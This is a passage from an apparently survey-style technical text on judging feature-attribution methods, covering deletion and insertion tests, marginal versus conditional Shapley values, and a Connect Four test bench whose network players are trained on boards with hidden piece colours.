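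Wäldchen and colleagues reproduce the masks that this approach found for a photograph of a bird. With four versions of the optimiser, the pixels that best preserved the label "bird" formed the shape of a bird's head that was not in the photograph. A plain gradient map of the same photograph did not show this head. The shape is visible in the masks because the noise does not depend on the pixels next to it. A group of dark pixels from a dark area would normally blend into its surroundings, but random colours around the group give it an outline. An optimiser that can produce any outline will tend to produce one to which the network responds strongly, which Wäldchen and colleagues call a "superstimulus".

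The mask preserves the label, as the optimiser was set up to do, but it is a bad explanation of why the network recognised the original photograph, which contained no such head. One photograph can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a misleading map can get an excellent score in a removal test.

The head would probably disappear if the noise followed the true distribution of the missing pixels given the visible ones, because dark pixels would then mostly have dark neighbours. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs. Macdonald and colleagues also had a reason to avoid it, citing earlier work suggesting that a fill adapted to the data can hide what a classifier relies on. For example, if the fill restores a bird's real head from its visible body, hiding the head doesn't change the network's output, even if the network relies only on heads.

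### Removal scores in recent work

Despite these problems, deletion and insertion areas remain standard measures. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) go further than Macdonald and colleagues by training a second network to produce maps with the best possible areas, measured as the insertion area minus the deletion area. The trained maps averaged 0.494 over four image classifiers. The next best average was 0.455, for a method tested on only three of the four. On one classifier, the trained maps ranked only fifth.

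A high score is weak evidence that a map is good if the map was trained to get that score. Møller and colleagues offer some independent support for their maps, which changed almost completely when they randomised the classifier's weights. The maps are therefore not just outlines of whatever object is in the picture. They also trained with three kinds of fill, so the maps are less likely to depend on the quirks of any one fill. But all three fills produce images unlike real photographs, and the choice of fill changes the scores a lot. For one classifier, the trained maps scored 0.466 when the hidden pixels were replaced with black and 0.261 when they were replaced with a blur, though the order of the three methods in that comparison stayed the same.

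*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) uses the same measures to question attempts to keep an explanation on the manifold. Kavak and Wachinger study integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image (usually black) to the real one. The images along a straight path look unnatural, so several groups have used generative models to find curved paths through more realistic images. Kavak and Wachinger found that a straight path from random noise did as well as these curved paths or better, on three datasets and two classifiers. They also note that one of the generative methods steers its paths with a reward trained on its own test metric.

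This suggests that the earlier gains came from replacing the black reference image rather than from realistic paths. It is less clear that realism is useless, because deletion and insertion tests score a map by the network's output on unrealistic images, and a method that avoids such images may not score better. Kavak and Wachinger also checked whether the maps found the right object and responded to the chosen class, and straight paths did well on those checks too.

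In text, removing words also leaves broken sentences. Some newer tests therefore keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that these tests favour methods with high scores overall. If two maps rank the words identically but have average scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the first keeps twice as many words and will usually preserve more of the model's output. Huang and Chan raise each map's scores to a power chosen so that all maps keep the same expected number of words. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test still replaces each dropped word with a vector of zeros, which is unusual input for a language model.

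### Marginal and conditional filling

Shapley values also depend on what replaces the missing features. The two ways of filling them in from the first section have simple formulas. Let a stand for the values of the revealed features and b for possible values of the hidden ones. The marginal value function ignores a when it chooses b:

v(S) = Σ p(b) · f(a, b)

The conditional value function takes a into account:

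v(S) = Σ p(b | a) · f(a, b)

Both sums run over all values of b. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums. The marginal version gives off-manifold Shapley values, and the conditional version gives on-manifold ones.

Suppose x₁ is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model f outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Revealed features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
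|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. Marginal filling then draws x₁ at random, independently of x₂, which gives an average output of 0.5. Half of the time, the model receives the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. Conditional filling sets x₁ to 1, the only value possible given x₂.

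A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Under marginal filling, the values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under conditional filling, both are 0.25, because the feature added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing.

Marginal filling correctly shows that f ignores x₂, but it can give different explanations for models that agree on every input that can occur. For example, the model g = x₂ gives the same output as f on both possible inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Marginal filling gives g the opposite explanation, 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, only because the two models differ on inputs that never occur. Conditional filling gives 0.25 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂ in both models.

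Someone can therefore change a network's behaviour off the manifold, and so change its explanations, without changing its behaviour on real data. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the change. Wäldchen and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated such changes for gradient maps, LRP, LIME and DeepSHAP, among others.

### The dispute over on-manifold values

Frye and colleagues argue for conditional filling and tested it on a task with a known answer. They generated data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden coin flip. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were copies of the opposite result. A detector learned to find every outlier, and a correct explanation should give the first five features the highest scores. Off-manifold Shapley values, which use marginal filling, failed to do so for about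 a quarter of the outliers at very low noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. On-manifold values, which use conditional filling, failed far less often. The off-manifold values failed because marginal filling combines features from points with different coin flips, which creates new outliers.

The reference answer in this experiment is task truth, which suits a method that follows the data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that conditional filling confuses setting a feature with observing it. Setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, whereas observing that x₂ is 1 reveals what x₁ must be. They argue that an explanation of the model should measure the effect of setting the feature, because otherwise a feature can get credit for being correlated with one that the model uses.

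Conditional filling is also hard to carry out. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with averaging the model's output over the data points that match the revealed features. When features are continuous, usually only the original point matches, even if just one feature is revealed. Revealing any one feature then gives the model's output on the full input, so all features get the same score.

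Frye and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem. They either train a generative model to produce plausible values for the hidden features, or train a second network to predict the first network's output from partly hidden inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the second network fits a finite dataset perfectly, it produces the same simple averages and has the same problem. Restricting how closely it can fit the data may prevent this. In a game, one can instead train the player itself on partly hidden boards.

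Which values to prefer depends largely on what one wants to know, as in the loan and gene examples from the previous section. No person or method can tell that f uses x₁ and g uses x₂ from only the data and the model's outputs on it.

### Compromises

Yeh and colleagues propose to weight the model's output by how probable the input is. Their Joint Baseline Shapley values use fixed reference values b′ for the hidden features:

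v(S) = f(a, b′) · p(a, b′)

Multiplying the model's output f by the input's probability density p makes improbable inputs count for little, whatever the model does with them. Taufiq and colleagues object that this explains the product of f and p rather than f. In their example, two independent features have standard normal distributions and the model is f = exp(x₁²/2). Multiplying f by p cancels x₁ and leaves a function of x₂ alone. The version that averages over reference values therefore gives x₁ no credit, although it is the only feature the model uses.

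Taufiq and colleagues instead keep the idea of setting features by hand but discard unrealistic results. Their method, ManifoldShap, requires a region Z of inputs that count as realistic. In the simplest case, where setting one input to the model leaves the others unchanged, the value function is

v(S) = Σ p(b) · f(a, b) / Σ p(b)

with both sums restricted to those b for which (a, b) lies in Z. For the two identical coins, Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). If x₂ alone is known to be 1, the only realistic input is (1, 1), so v is 1 and both features get 0.25. The compromise gives the same answer as conditional filling.

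The methods give different results when the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ nine times out of ten. Conditional filling gives x₁ a Shapley value of 0.3 and x₂ a value of 0.2. If Z includes all four combinations of values, since all of them occur, ManifoldShap discards nothing and gives 0.5 and 0, like marginal filling. If Z excludes the two rarer combinations, ManifoldShap again gives 0.25 each. The explanation therefore depends on which rare inputs one counts as unrealistic. Taufiq and colleagues suggest training a classifier to decide this, which in most applications adds another approximate model.

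### A test on Atari games

Using a game does not by itself solve these problems. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) trained networks to play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders from screen pixels. They compared five methods that make saliency maps by altering parts of the input, including LIME and RISE (the method Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with their tests). They ran an insertion test on 1,000 screens from each game, restoring about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, once starting from a black screen and once from random colours.

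They also separated such a network's estimate of how good the current situation is from its estimate of how much better the chosen action is than the situation in general. The second estimate, called the advantage, is closer to the reason for a move. SARFA, which looks for changes specific to the chosen action, did best on the advantage overall. The scores below are areas under the insertion curve for the advantage, so higher is better.

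| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, random colours | Random map, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

When the test started from a black screen, SARFA beat a random map in all four games. When it started from random colours, SARFA lost to a random map in all four, though scores varied so much between screens that the smaller gaps mean little. SARFA had used black patches to compute its maps. When Huber and colleagues had it blur the screen instead, it beat the random map in the random-colour test for Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders, but did only about as well as a random map in the black test. Much of the score therefore depended on whether the method and the test hid pixels in a similar way. Huber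 and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find maps that worked in both tests, but this did not prevent the problem.

Black is the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch over a ghost in Pac-Man leaves a screen that the game might well show, but one over part of a wall leaves a maze that does not exist. Huber and colleagues had no list of possible screens or their probabilities, and their networks had never trained on partly hidden screens. They could show that the two fills favoured different methods, but had no independent way to decide which result to believe.

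## Choosing a game and fixing its data distribution

A board game has fewer possible inputs than an Atari game, and its rules determine which inputs can occur. Most board games are still unsuitable for other reasons, and even for a suitable game, "known distribution" can mean several things.

### What a suitable game needs

Wäldchen and colleagues look for games with a small, discrete input and logic complex enough to justify using a neural network. To judge whether a player with a partial view of the board chose well, the evaluator also needs a solver, a program that finds the correct move in any position. The player must also be able to work out the legal moves from what it can see. Otherwise it may lose by trying an impossible move, and that loss is little evidence of how well a saliency map picked out the important pieces.

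The table compares seven games on these points. In Minesweeper the hidden information would be the numbers on opened squares, and in the other games it would be the colours of the pieces.

| Game | Squares | Is a network a sensible choice? | Exact solver | Legal moves when information is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | No | Yes | Known |
| Minesweeper, 4×4 | 16 | Hardly | Yes | Known |
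| Connect Four | 42 | Yes | Yes | Known |
| Hex, 7×7 | 49 | Yes | Yes, but win or loss only | Known |
| Othello | 64 | Yes | No practical one | Unknown |
| Go, 9×9 | 81 | Yes | No practical one | Mostly known |
| Chess | 64 | Yes | Only for endings with few pieces | Unknown |

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions. A small table can hold the best move for each, so playing it doesn't require a network, or a saliency map to explain one.

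In Minesweeper, a single player opens squares and tries to avoid hidden mines, using numbers that show how many neighbouring squares contain one. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses a version with 16 features, which is near the limit for computing Shapley values exactly. A solver for such a small board can list all the mine layouts that agree with the visible numbers. With three mines, for example, there are at most 560. But Minesweeper has no opponent, so two saliency methods cannot play against each other.

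Hex is the closest alternative to Connect Four. The players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The 7×7 board has about 10²² positions, far more than Connect Four. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, tested game-playing networks against exact solvers for both games. Their Connect Four solver evaluates any position in under a second and reports how many moves remain until the end. The Hex solver takes up to a minute for most positions and reports only who wins, so all moves in a lost position count as equally good, even if one loses at once and another delays the loss for ten moves. Boige and colleagues had no practical exact solver for Othello or 9×9 Go, so they measured their networks against another program.

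### Hiding colours but not legal moves

With the colours hidden, a player can still tell which moves are legal in Connect Four and in Hex, where any free cell is legal. This is not possible in Othello, because a new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another of the player's discs.

Wäldchen and colleagues also count Go among the games in which knowing the occupied squares is enough to determine the legal moves, which is nearly true. A player may put a stone on almost any free point, but most versions of the rules forbid suicide, a move that captures nothing and leaves the player's own stones without an adjacent free point. The ko rule also forbids retaking a stone immediately if that would repeat the previous position. Whether either rule forbids a move depends on the colours of the stones. An evaluator could give the player a list of legal moves, but the list would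 sometimes reveal part of the hidden information.

Chess is much less suitable because a player who does not know which pieces are its own cannot tell which ones it may move, or whether its king is in check. Hiding a piece's type as well would conceal how it moves. Researchers who want a score for each piece therefore tend to remove pieces from the board instead of hiding their color or type.

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, does this to explain the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish. The features are the pieces, and v(S) is the engine's estimate of White's chance of winning when only the pieces in S are on the board. Both kings have to stay in place in every sample because the engine cannot evaluate a position without them, so they never get a score. Spinnato shows a tournament position in which the best move is a king move,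 and the explanation cannot give the king any credit for it.

Some reduced boards are illegal even when both kings are kept. If a black pawn stands between White's rook and the black king, removing the pawn leaves Black in check with White to move, which is illegal. Spinnato's program then gives the turn to the other side. If the board is still illegal, the program assigns it a value of 0.5, as for a draw. The score for a piece like this pawn may therefore include the effect of losing a turn, or a draw value that no engine calculated. Spinnato also notes that many of the legal boards could not arise from the original game, and recommends the scores as a teaching aid rather than a guide to choosing moves.

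Removing a piece is also different from hiding it. In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn gets a score in Black's favour because White could give checkmate on several of the reduced boards without it. This may be useful to a student, but the engine is evaluating a different position on those boards, whereas a Connect Four player with hidden colours has to choose a move in the same position with less information. Removing pieces would work even worse in Connect Four, where it would leave other pieces with nothing beneath them.

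### The reachable positions

A game's "known distribution" may mean the set of positions that can occur, how often a particular way of playing produces each position, or how probable each arrangement of hidden colours is on a partly hidden board. The rules alone determine only the set of possible positions.

For Connect Four, the set of reachable positions is known exactly. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 CONNECTFOUR on Consumer Grade Hardware*, confirmed an earlier count of 4,531,985,219,092, including finished games. Marking each of the 42 squares red, blue or empty gives about 1.1 × 10²⁰ boards, of which only about one in 24 million is reachable. A method that changes squares at random will therefore nearly always produce an unreachable board.

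Böck's program stores the set of positions using binary decision diagrams instead of listing each position separately. These diagrams are graphs in which each node represents a yes-or-no property of the board, such as whether a certain square holds a red piece. The branches that match a given board lead to an end point marked "true" if the board belongs to the set and "false" if it does not. Boards with common patterns share parts of the graph, so about 60 million nodes are enough for all 4.53 trillion positions.

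To solve the game, the program starts from full boards and works backwards, one piece at a time:

- A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position.
- It is a draw if no move does that but at least one leads to a draw.
- Otherwise it is a loss.

Positions in which the previous move completed a line of four also count as losses for the player to move. The table of outcomes takes 89.6 GB, and Böck computed it in 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory. Other researchers had estimated that an earlier method would need 93 days. The first player wins by starting in the centre column, and with perfect play on both sides the win takes 41 plies (moves by either player). Of the other six opening moves, two draw and four lose.

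This is a strong solution, which covers every reachable position. A weak solution gives only the outcome from the starting position and a strategy that secures it. Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, points out that such a strategy may miss a win that an opponent's mistake has made possible. For example, a weak solution that guarantees a draw may still only draw after the opponent blunders. A weak solution would be of little use for testing saliency maps, because players who see only part of the board blunder often. Strong solutions quickly become impractical in larger games. Takizawa tried to list the reachable positions of Othello on a reduced 6×6 board and ran out of storage after 4.47 trillion, with 25 of the 36 squares filled.

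A table can now replace the network in Connect Four, as in tic-tac-toe, but a network trained on Connect Four cannot simply have memorised such a table. In their main Connect Four experiment, Boige and colleagues trained each network on 2.4 million batches of 256 examples. Even if no example had repeated, these would have covered about 0.014% of the reachable positions. In the rest, the network has to choose moves using features they share with the positions it was trained on, and a saliency map is supposed to identify those features.

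### How often each position occurs

The list of reachable positions includes both sensible openings and positions from games in which both players keep missing wins, but how often each position occurs depends on who is playing. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two networks trained on different kinds of play. One learned Othello from 20 million artificial games, sampled uniformly from the possible sequences of moves. The other learned chess from 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. Anyone can generate more Othello games from exactly the same distribution, but this isn't possible for the chess games because nobody can write down how the people on Lichess choose their moves.

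A simple rule for choosing moves doesn't make all positions equally likely. If both Connect Four players choose columns at random, there are 7³ = 343 equally likely ways to play the first three moves, but they lead to only 238 different positions. Red pieces at the bottom of columns 1 and 2 with a blue piece at the bottom of column 3 can arise in two ways, since red can play column 1 or column 2 first. Three pieces stacked in column 1 can arise in only one way. The first position is therefore twice as likely, with probability 2/343 rather than 1/343.

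If one player is much better than random, most positions no longer occur. Takizawa considered games in which one player, either the first or the second, always makes a fixed optimal move and the other may make any legal move. A table covering these games needs about 342 million positions, roughly one in 13,000 of those the rules allow. Many boards that are on-manifold for random players are therefore off-manifold for a network trained only on such games.

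For evaluation, Boige and colleagues collected 1,500 Connect Four positions from random play and 1,500 from games in which the solver played itself with occasional random moves. The random games produced very varied positions but tended to end early, so the team balanced that sample by the number of moves played and the number remaining. Balancing covers more kinds of position, but their frequencies no longer match those of any actual way of playing. The positions from the solver's games were closer to what a competent player would meet.

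When a network learns by playing itself, its games change as it improves. In the training method that Boige and colleagues studied, each batch mixes positions from older and newer versions of the network. To fix the distribution, researchers must specify which version plays, whether it always plays the move it rates highest or sometimes plays others, and which positions from its games are sampled. Otherwise, two studies of the same game can use different distributions even if both are described as known.

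### What a partly hidden board gives away

The conditional distribution follows from the frequencies. If a is the visible part of the board, including which squares are occupied, and b is an arrangement of the hidden colours, then

p(b | a) = p(a, b) / p(a)

Here p(a, b) is how often the complete board occurs, and p(a) is the sum of p(a, b) over all arrangements b that fit the visible part. The list of reachable positions determines which arrangements have zero probability, but not the probabilities of the others.

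The smallest interesting case is a board with two pieces. Böck's table lists 49 such positions. In 42 of them the pieces are in different columns: there are 21 pairs of columns, and the red piece can be in either column of the pair. In the other seven, blue has played on top of red. If we hide both colours, the boards look like one of these two examples:

```
row 2   .  .  .  .  .  .  .        .  .  ?  .  .  .  .
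row 1   .  .  ?  .  ?  .  .        .  .  ?  .  .  .  .
col     1  2  3  4  5  6  7        1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Two arrangements are possible on the left but only one on the right, because red moves first and must have the lower piece. Hiding both colours therefore removes one bit of information on the left and none on the right.

The probabilities of the two arrangements on the left depend on how the players choose their moves. If both choose columns at random, each arrangement has a probability of 0.5. Suppose instead that the pieces are in columns 4 and 5, and that red opens in column 4, the centre, 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other six columns at random. Blue still plays at random. Red then opens in column 5 with probability 0.2/6, or about 0.033, so the piece in column 4 is red with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.033) = 0.96. If red always opens in the centre, that piece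 is certain to be red, although the rules and the reachable positions are the same.

### When hiding a piece changes nothing

On the eight-piece board from the first section, a player could infer the colour of a single hidden piece by counting the visible pieces of each colour. This works with any number of pieces, because a board with t pieces has t/2 of each colour if t is even and one extra red piece if t is odd.

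This affects any test that fills in hidden colours from the exact conditional distribution. Let N be the set of all colour features on a board. The test that hides only feature i measures v(N) − v(N without i). The hidden colour is certain, so the fill always restores the original board, the two values are equal and every piece scores zero. The result would be the same for a perfect player, a terrible one and the network from earlier that plays column 6 because of the blue row.

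Wäldchen and colleagues choose Connect Four partly because neighbouring squares depend on each other less than neighbouring pixels do. They note that a random arrangement of pieces can still be a valid position if the numbers of red and blue pieces are balanced, whereas random pixels almost never form a valid photograph. But the balance requirement also makes it possible to infer a single hidden colour. Some balanced arrangements are also impossible, such as a board containing only a blue piece with a red one on top of it.

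Hiding the colours of more pieces does not necessarily change the output. In the position from the first section, red wins by adding a fourth piece to three on the bottom row. Suppose we hide the colours of all three. Four of the eight pieces on the board must be red, and only one of the visible pieces is, so the three hidden pieces must be red and the output again stays the same. In general, if r hidden pieces are red and b are blue, there are at most (r + b)!/(r! b!) ways to colour them, which is 1 when all the hidden pieces have the same colour.

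A deletion test based on the exact conditional distribution could therefore score the wrong map higher. Hiding the three deciding pieces has no effect, so a map that correctly ranks them highest scores badly at first. A map that ranks one deciding piece and one blue piece highest may score better, because hiding both leaves it unclear which is which. Both maps would be tested on-manifold, so staying on the manifold is not enough to make a test sensible.

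Shapley values avoid part of the problem because they also include what a colour adds when many others are hidden. On the board with single pieces in columns 3 and 5, suppose a network gives column 4 a probability of 0.6, or 0.4 if the colours are swapped. If both arrangements are equally likely, v is 0.5 with no colours revealed and 0.6 with one or both. Each piece then has a Shapley value of 0.05, while hiding one colour at a time gives both pieces zero.

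Beechey and colleagues find the same pattern for a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a sign showing a direction and a distance. Either part of the sign alone identifies the junction, so hiding one part does not change which way the car turns, yet each part has a Shapley value of 0.25.

In Connect Four, revealing the important pieces works better than hiding them. If the player sees only the colours of the three red pieces on the bottom row, the other five pieces must be one red and four blue, which can be arranged in at most five ways. Column 6 wins in all of them, so the player can find the winning move without knowing which arrangement is correct. Seeing three blue pieces instead would not be enough to show that column 6 wins.

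Revealing a limited share of the colours also leaves much uncertainty on fuller boards. If a board has 20 pieces and the colours of five red and five blue ones are hidden, the counts alone allow 252 arrangements. Some of these may be unreachable, and the rest need not be equally likely. An exact player would have to weight each possible arrangement by how often it occurs. A trained network may learn only a rough approximation, or never learn to count the pieces. Hiding a single colour could then change its output even though the rest of the board determines that colour.

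## Training a player on partly hidden boards

Wäldchen and colleagues avoid filling in hidden colours by training the player on boards where some colours are missing. Beechey and colleagues use a road-sign example to show why a network's behaviour on partial inputs matters. Two cars turn right at a junction where the sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. Car A follows the arrow, and picks a direction at random if it can't see one. Car B also turns right if it sees only the distance. The cars behave identically when the whole sign is visible, but the arrow's Shapley value is 0.5 for car A and 0.25 for car B. An analyst has to assume how an ordinary network would behave without the arrow, but can test a network trained on partial inputs by hiding the arrow.

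### Hiding a colour

Wäldchen and colleagues hide a piece's colour by setting its entry in the network's red or blue input grid to zero. They leave the third grid, which marks the open squares, unchanged.

| Square | Red grid | Blue grid | Open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red piece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue piece | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Piece with hidden colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty square | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third grid is redundant on a fully visible board, but it is essential once colours are hidden, because a hidden piece would otherwise look like an empty square. The same problem arises in networks for tabular data when a hidden value looks like a real zero. One of the networks in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) therefore receives an extra input for each feature to mark whether it is hidden.

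Before each move in training, the program draws a share p uniformly between 0 and a maximum. On a board with t pieces, it then hides the colours of p·t randomly chosen pieces, rounded down. The maximum is 0.5 for the player called PI-50 and 1 for PI-100, while a third player, FI, always sees everything. The network has no memory, so it cannot use a colour it saw one move earlier.

Drawing the share of hidden colours first makes lightly and heavily masked boards about equally common. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) instead hides each feature independently with probability 1/2 during training. On a board with 40 pieces, that rule would hide between 10 and 30 colours 99.9% of the time, so almost no training boards would be nearly fully visible or nearly fully masked. The paper therefore also trains its network on fully visible and fully masked inputs.

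Because of the rounding in the Connect Four recipe, PI-50 trains on eight-piece boards with zero, one, two or three colours hidden, each a quarter of the time, but practically never with four. PI-100 likewise practically never trains on a board with all colours hidden, although a full Shapley calculation needs the network's output on that board. Anyone repeating the study could avoid this by drawing the number of visible colours directly, from zero to all of them, as Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) do with image patches in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. Another option is to start with few hidden features and raise the share steadily during training, as in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024). A player trained this way might get worse at fully visible boards towards the end, when it rarely trains on them.

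### The network and its training

The three grids pass through four convolutional layers, each with 3×3 filters and 512 channels. The first two layers keep the 6×7 shape by padding the edges with zeros, and the next two shrink it to 4×5 and then 2×3. The resulting 3,072 numbers go through five fully connected layers, one with 1,024 units and four with 512. All these layers use rectified linear units. A softmax turns the seven policy outputs into probabilities, and a tanh keeps the value output between −1 and 1. The network has about 11.6 million weights.

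Wäldchen and colleagues took most of this design from a 2019 master's thesis by Crespo and added two fully connected layers, which improved play. The strongest Connect Four programs that learn from rewards combine a network with a search through possible continuations. Wäldchen and colleagues left out the search because they wanted to explain the network's own decision.

The network learns by playing itself, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes a move more probable if the game then went better than the value output predicted, and less probable if it went worse. It limits each update by removing the incentive to change a move's probability by more than a set proportion, here 20%. A small bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the columns, discourages the network from settling on one move too early.

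| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Reward for a win, draw, loss | 1, 0, −1 |
| Reward for an illegal move, which ends the game | −2 |
| Discount factor | 0.75 |
| PPO clipping range | 0.2 |
| Weights of policy loss, value loss and entropy bonus | 1, 0.5, 0.01 |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.0001 |
| Updates | 4 steps after every 10 games |

With a discount factor of 0.75, a win ten steps away counts only 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06, times as much as an immediate one, so the network learns mainly from what happens in the next few moves. This suits a test based on immediate wins, but the player is probably a poor subject for studying how networks plan ahead.

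The network has to learn not to play in a full column from the penalty for doing so. When a game ends with an illegal move, only its final turn goes into the training data. In a talk on the study, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest filtering out illegal moves to extend the method to more games, though such a filter can reveal hidden colours. They do not report how many games the players trained for, so a replication would have to continue training until playing strength levels off.

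### How well the players play

Training on partly hidden boards is of little use if the resulting player is too weak for its moves to be worth explaining. Wäldchen and colleagues first tested their players against Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a program that chooses moves by simulating many continuations of the game and plays better with more simulations. Each win rate below comes from 1,000 games in which the network always played its most probable move. The last row shows how often the network's top choice matched the solver's move in a single game between two perfect solvers.

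| Test | Crespo's network | FI | PI-50 | PI-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, MCTS with 500 simulations | 0.920 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.684 |
| Win rate, MCTS with 1,000 simulations | 0.896 | 0.936 | 0.660 | 0.469 |
| Win rate, MCTS with 2,000 simulations | 0.825 | 0.910 | 0.497 | 0.328 |
| Optimal moves found, out of 41 | 38 | 39 | 39 | 29 |

Masked training clearly weakens the player. Against the strongest opponent, FI wins 91% of its games and PI-50 about half, a gap far larger than chance could produce in 1,000 games. The count of optimal moves does not show this gap at all. It covers only 41 closely related positions from perfect play, whereas games against MCTS lead to many others, including ones that follow a mistake. Still, PI-50 is a competent player that Wäldchen and colleagues could not beat themselves, and they chose it for their comparison of saliency methods.

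Beechey and colleagues object to retraining in general because learning from partial information may fail to converge. Even if it succeeds, the new player has solved a different problem and may not act as the original would have with the same features hidden. The win rates support this second objection, since they show that PI-50 is not equivalent to FI with some colours hidden. A map of PI-50's move therefore does not explain FI's. This rules out retraining for anyone who has to explain an existing network. It matters less for a test bench, where any reasonably strong network will do as long as its response to a partial board is meaningful.

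### Strength as colours disappear

In the comparison of saliency methods, PI-50 will see only the colours that a map ranks highest, and the map's score will depend on how well PI-50 then plays. This makes sense only if the player does better when it sees more. A network could instead adapt to a typical amount of missing information and play worse on fuller boards. A map might then score well for revealing useless colours because revealing the useful ones made the player worse.

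Wäldchen and colleagues therefore hid random colours and measured how long the player lasted against a perfect solver, how often it beat MCTS with 1,000 simulations, and how often it beat a copy of itself that saw the whole board. This time the players sampled their moves from the policy's probabilities. None beat the solver, but the length of the game shows how well they resisted. A random player lasts 12 turns on average, and a second solver lasts 41.

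FI and PI-50 got worse almost steadily on all three measures as more colours were hidden. FI started strongest but fell towards the level of a random player, as expected for a network trained only on boards with every colour visible. PI-50 started slightly lower but stayed better than random even with no colours visible. The positions of the pieces must therefore be useful even without the colours, perhaps because they show how high each column is.

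PI-100 behaved differently. With full information, it was the weakest of the three against the solver, and its games there got slightly longer as colours were hidden. Its win rates on the other two measures fell, so seeing more colours helped it somewhat. But judged by game length against the solver, a map that revealed less would have scored better, which is a good reason not to use PI-100 as the judge.

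Even for PI-50, the decline is steady only on average, over random selections on many boards. On a particular board, seeing one more colour can make the player's move worse. For example, a player that sees two of its own pieces in a row may do well to extend them, but seeing a third colour may lead it to choose a worse plan. A map therefore has to be scored over many games.

### Why PI-100 breaks down

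When more than half of the colours are hidden, PI-100's policy becomes essentially arbitrary on many boards. It may put most of its probability on one column for no good reason and switch to another when one more colour appears, whereas a uniform policy would at least reflect uncertainty about what to play. The problem showed up when Shapley values that included such boards were worse at finding the deciding pieces than values that left them out.

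The explanation is PI-100's training objective. Unfamiliar inputs are not the cause, because PI-100 did train on heavily masked boards. Suppose only columns 2 and 6 have room, and the visible colours leave two possibilities. With probability 0.6, column 6 wins and column 2 loses, and with probability 0.4, column 2 wins and column 6 loses.

First consider a network trained to predict the correct move, with a solver supplying the answers. The usual training objective is the log loss. If a is the visible part of the board, p(m | a) is the probability that move m is correct, and q(m) is the network's prediction, the average loss is

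L(q) = −Σ p(m | a) · log q(m)

This loss is smallest when q(m) = p(m | a). In the example, predicting 0.6 and 0.4 gives a loss of 0.67, while predicting 0.99 and 0.01 gives 1.85, because the loss is large when a confident prediction is wrong. Covert and colleagues prove that, for classifiers in general, training on random masks with this loss pushes the output towards the conditional probability of the label given the visible features, which is the average over hidden possibilities that a characteristic function should return.

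PI-100 instead learns from rewards. If π(m) is the probability that the policy plays m and Q(m) is the average result of doing so, the expected reward is

J(π) = Σ π(m) · Q(m)

In the example, Q is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for column 6 and −0.2 for column 2. The sum is linear in π, so the best policy always plays column 6. Revealing colours that raise the probability of column 6 from 0.6 to 0.9 would not change this policy, so those colours would get no credit.

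The problem is worse when the visible colours favour no move. If every Q(m) is the same, all policies earn the same average reward, so the reward doesn't steer training towards any of them. The learned policy then depends on the network's initial weights and on which games it happened to play. Only the entropy bonus favours a uniform policy, and it is weak. Spreading the probability evenly over seven columns instead of choosing one adds 0.01 × ln 7, or about 0.02, while the reward for a single game can range from −1 to 1. Wäldchen and colleagues also suspect that the bonus was too small.

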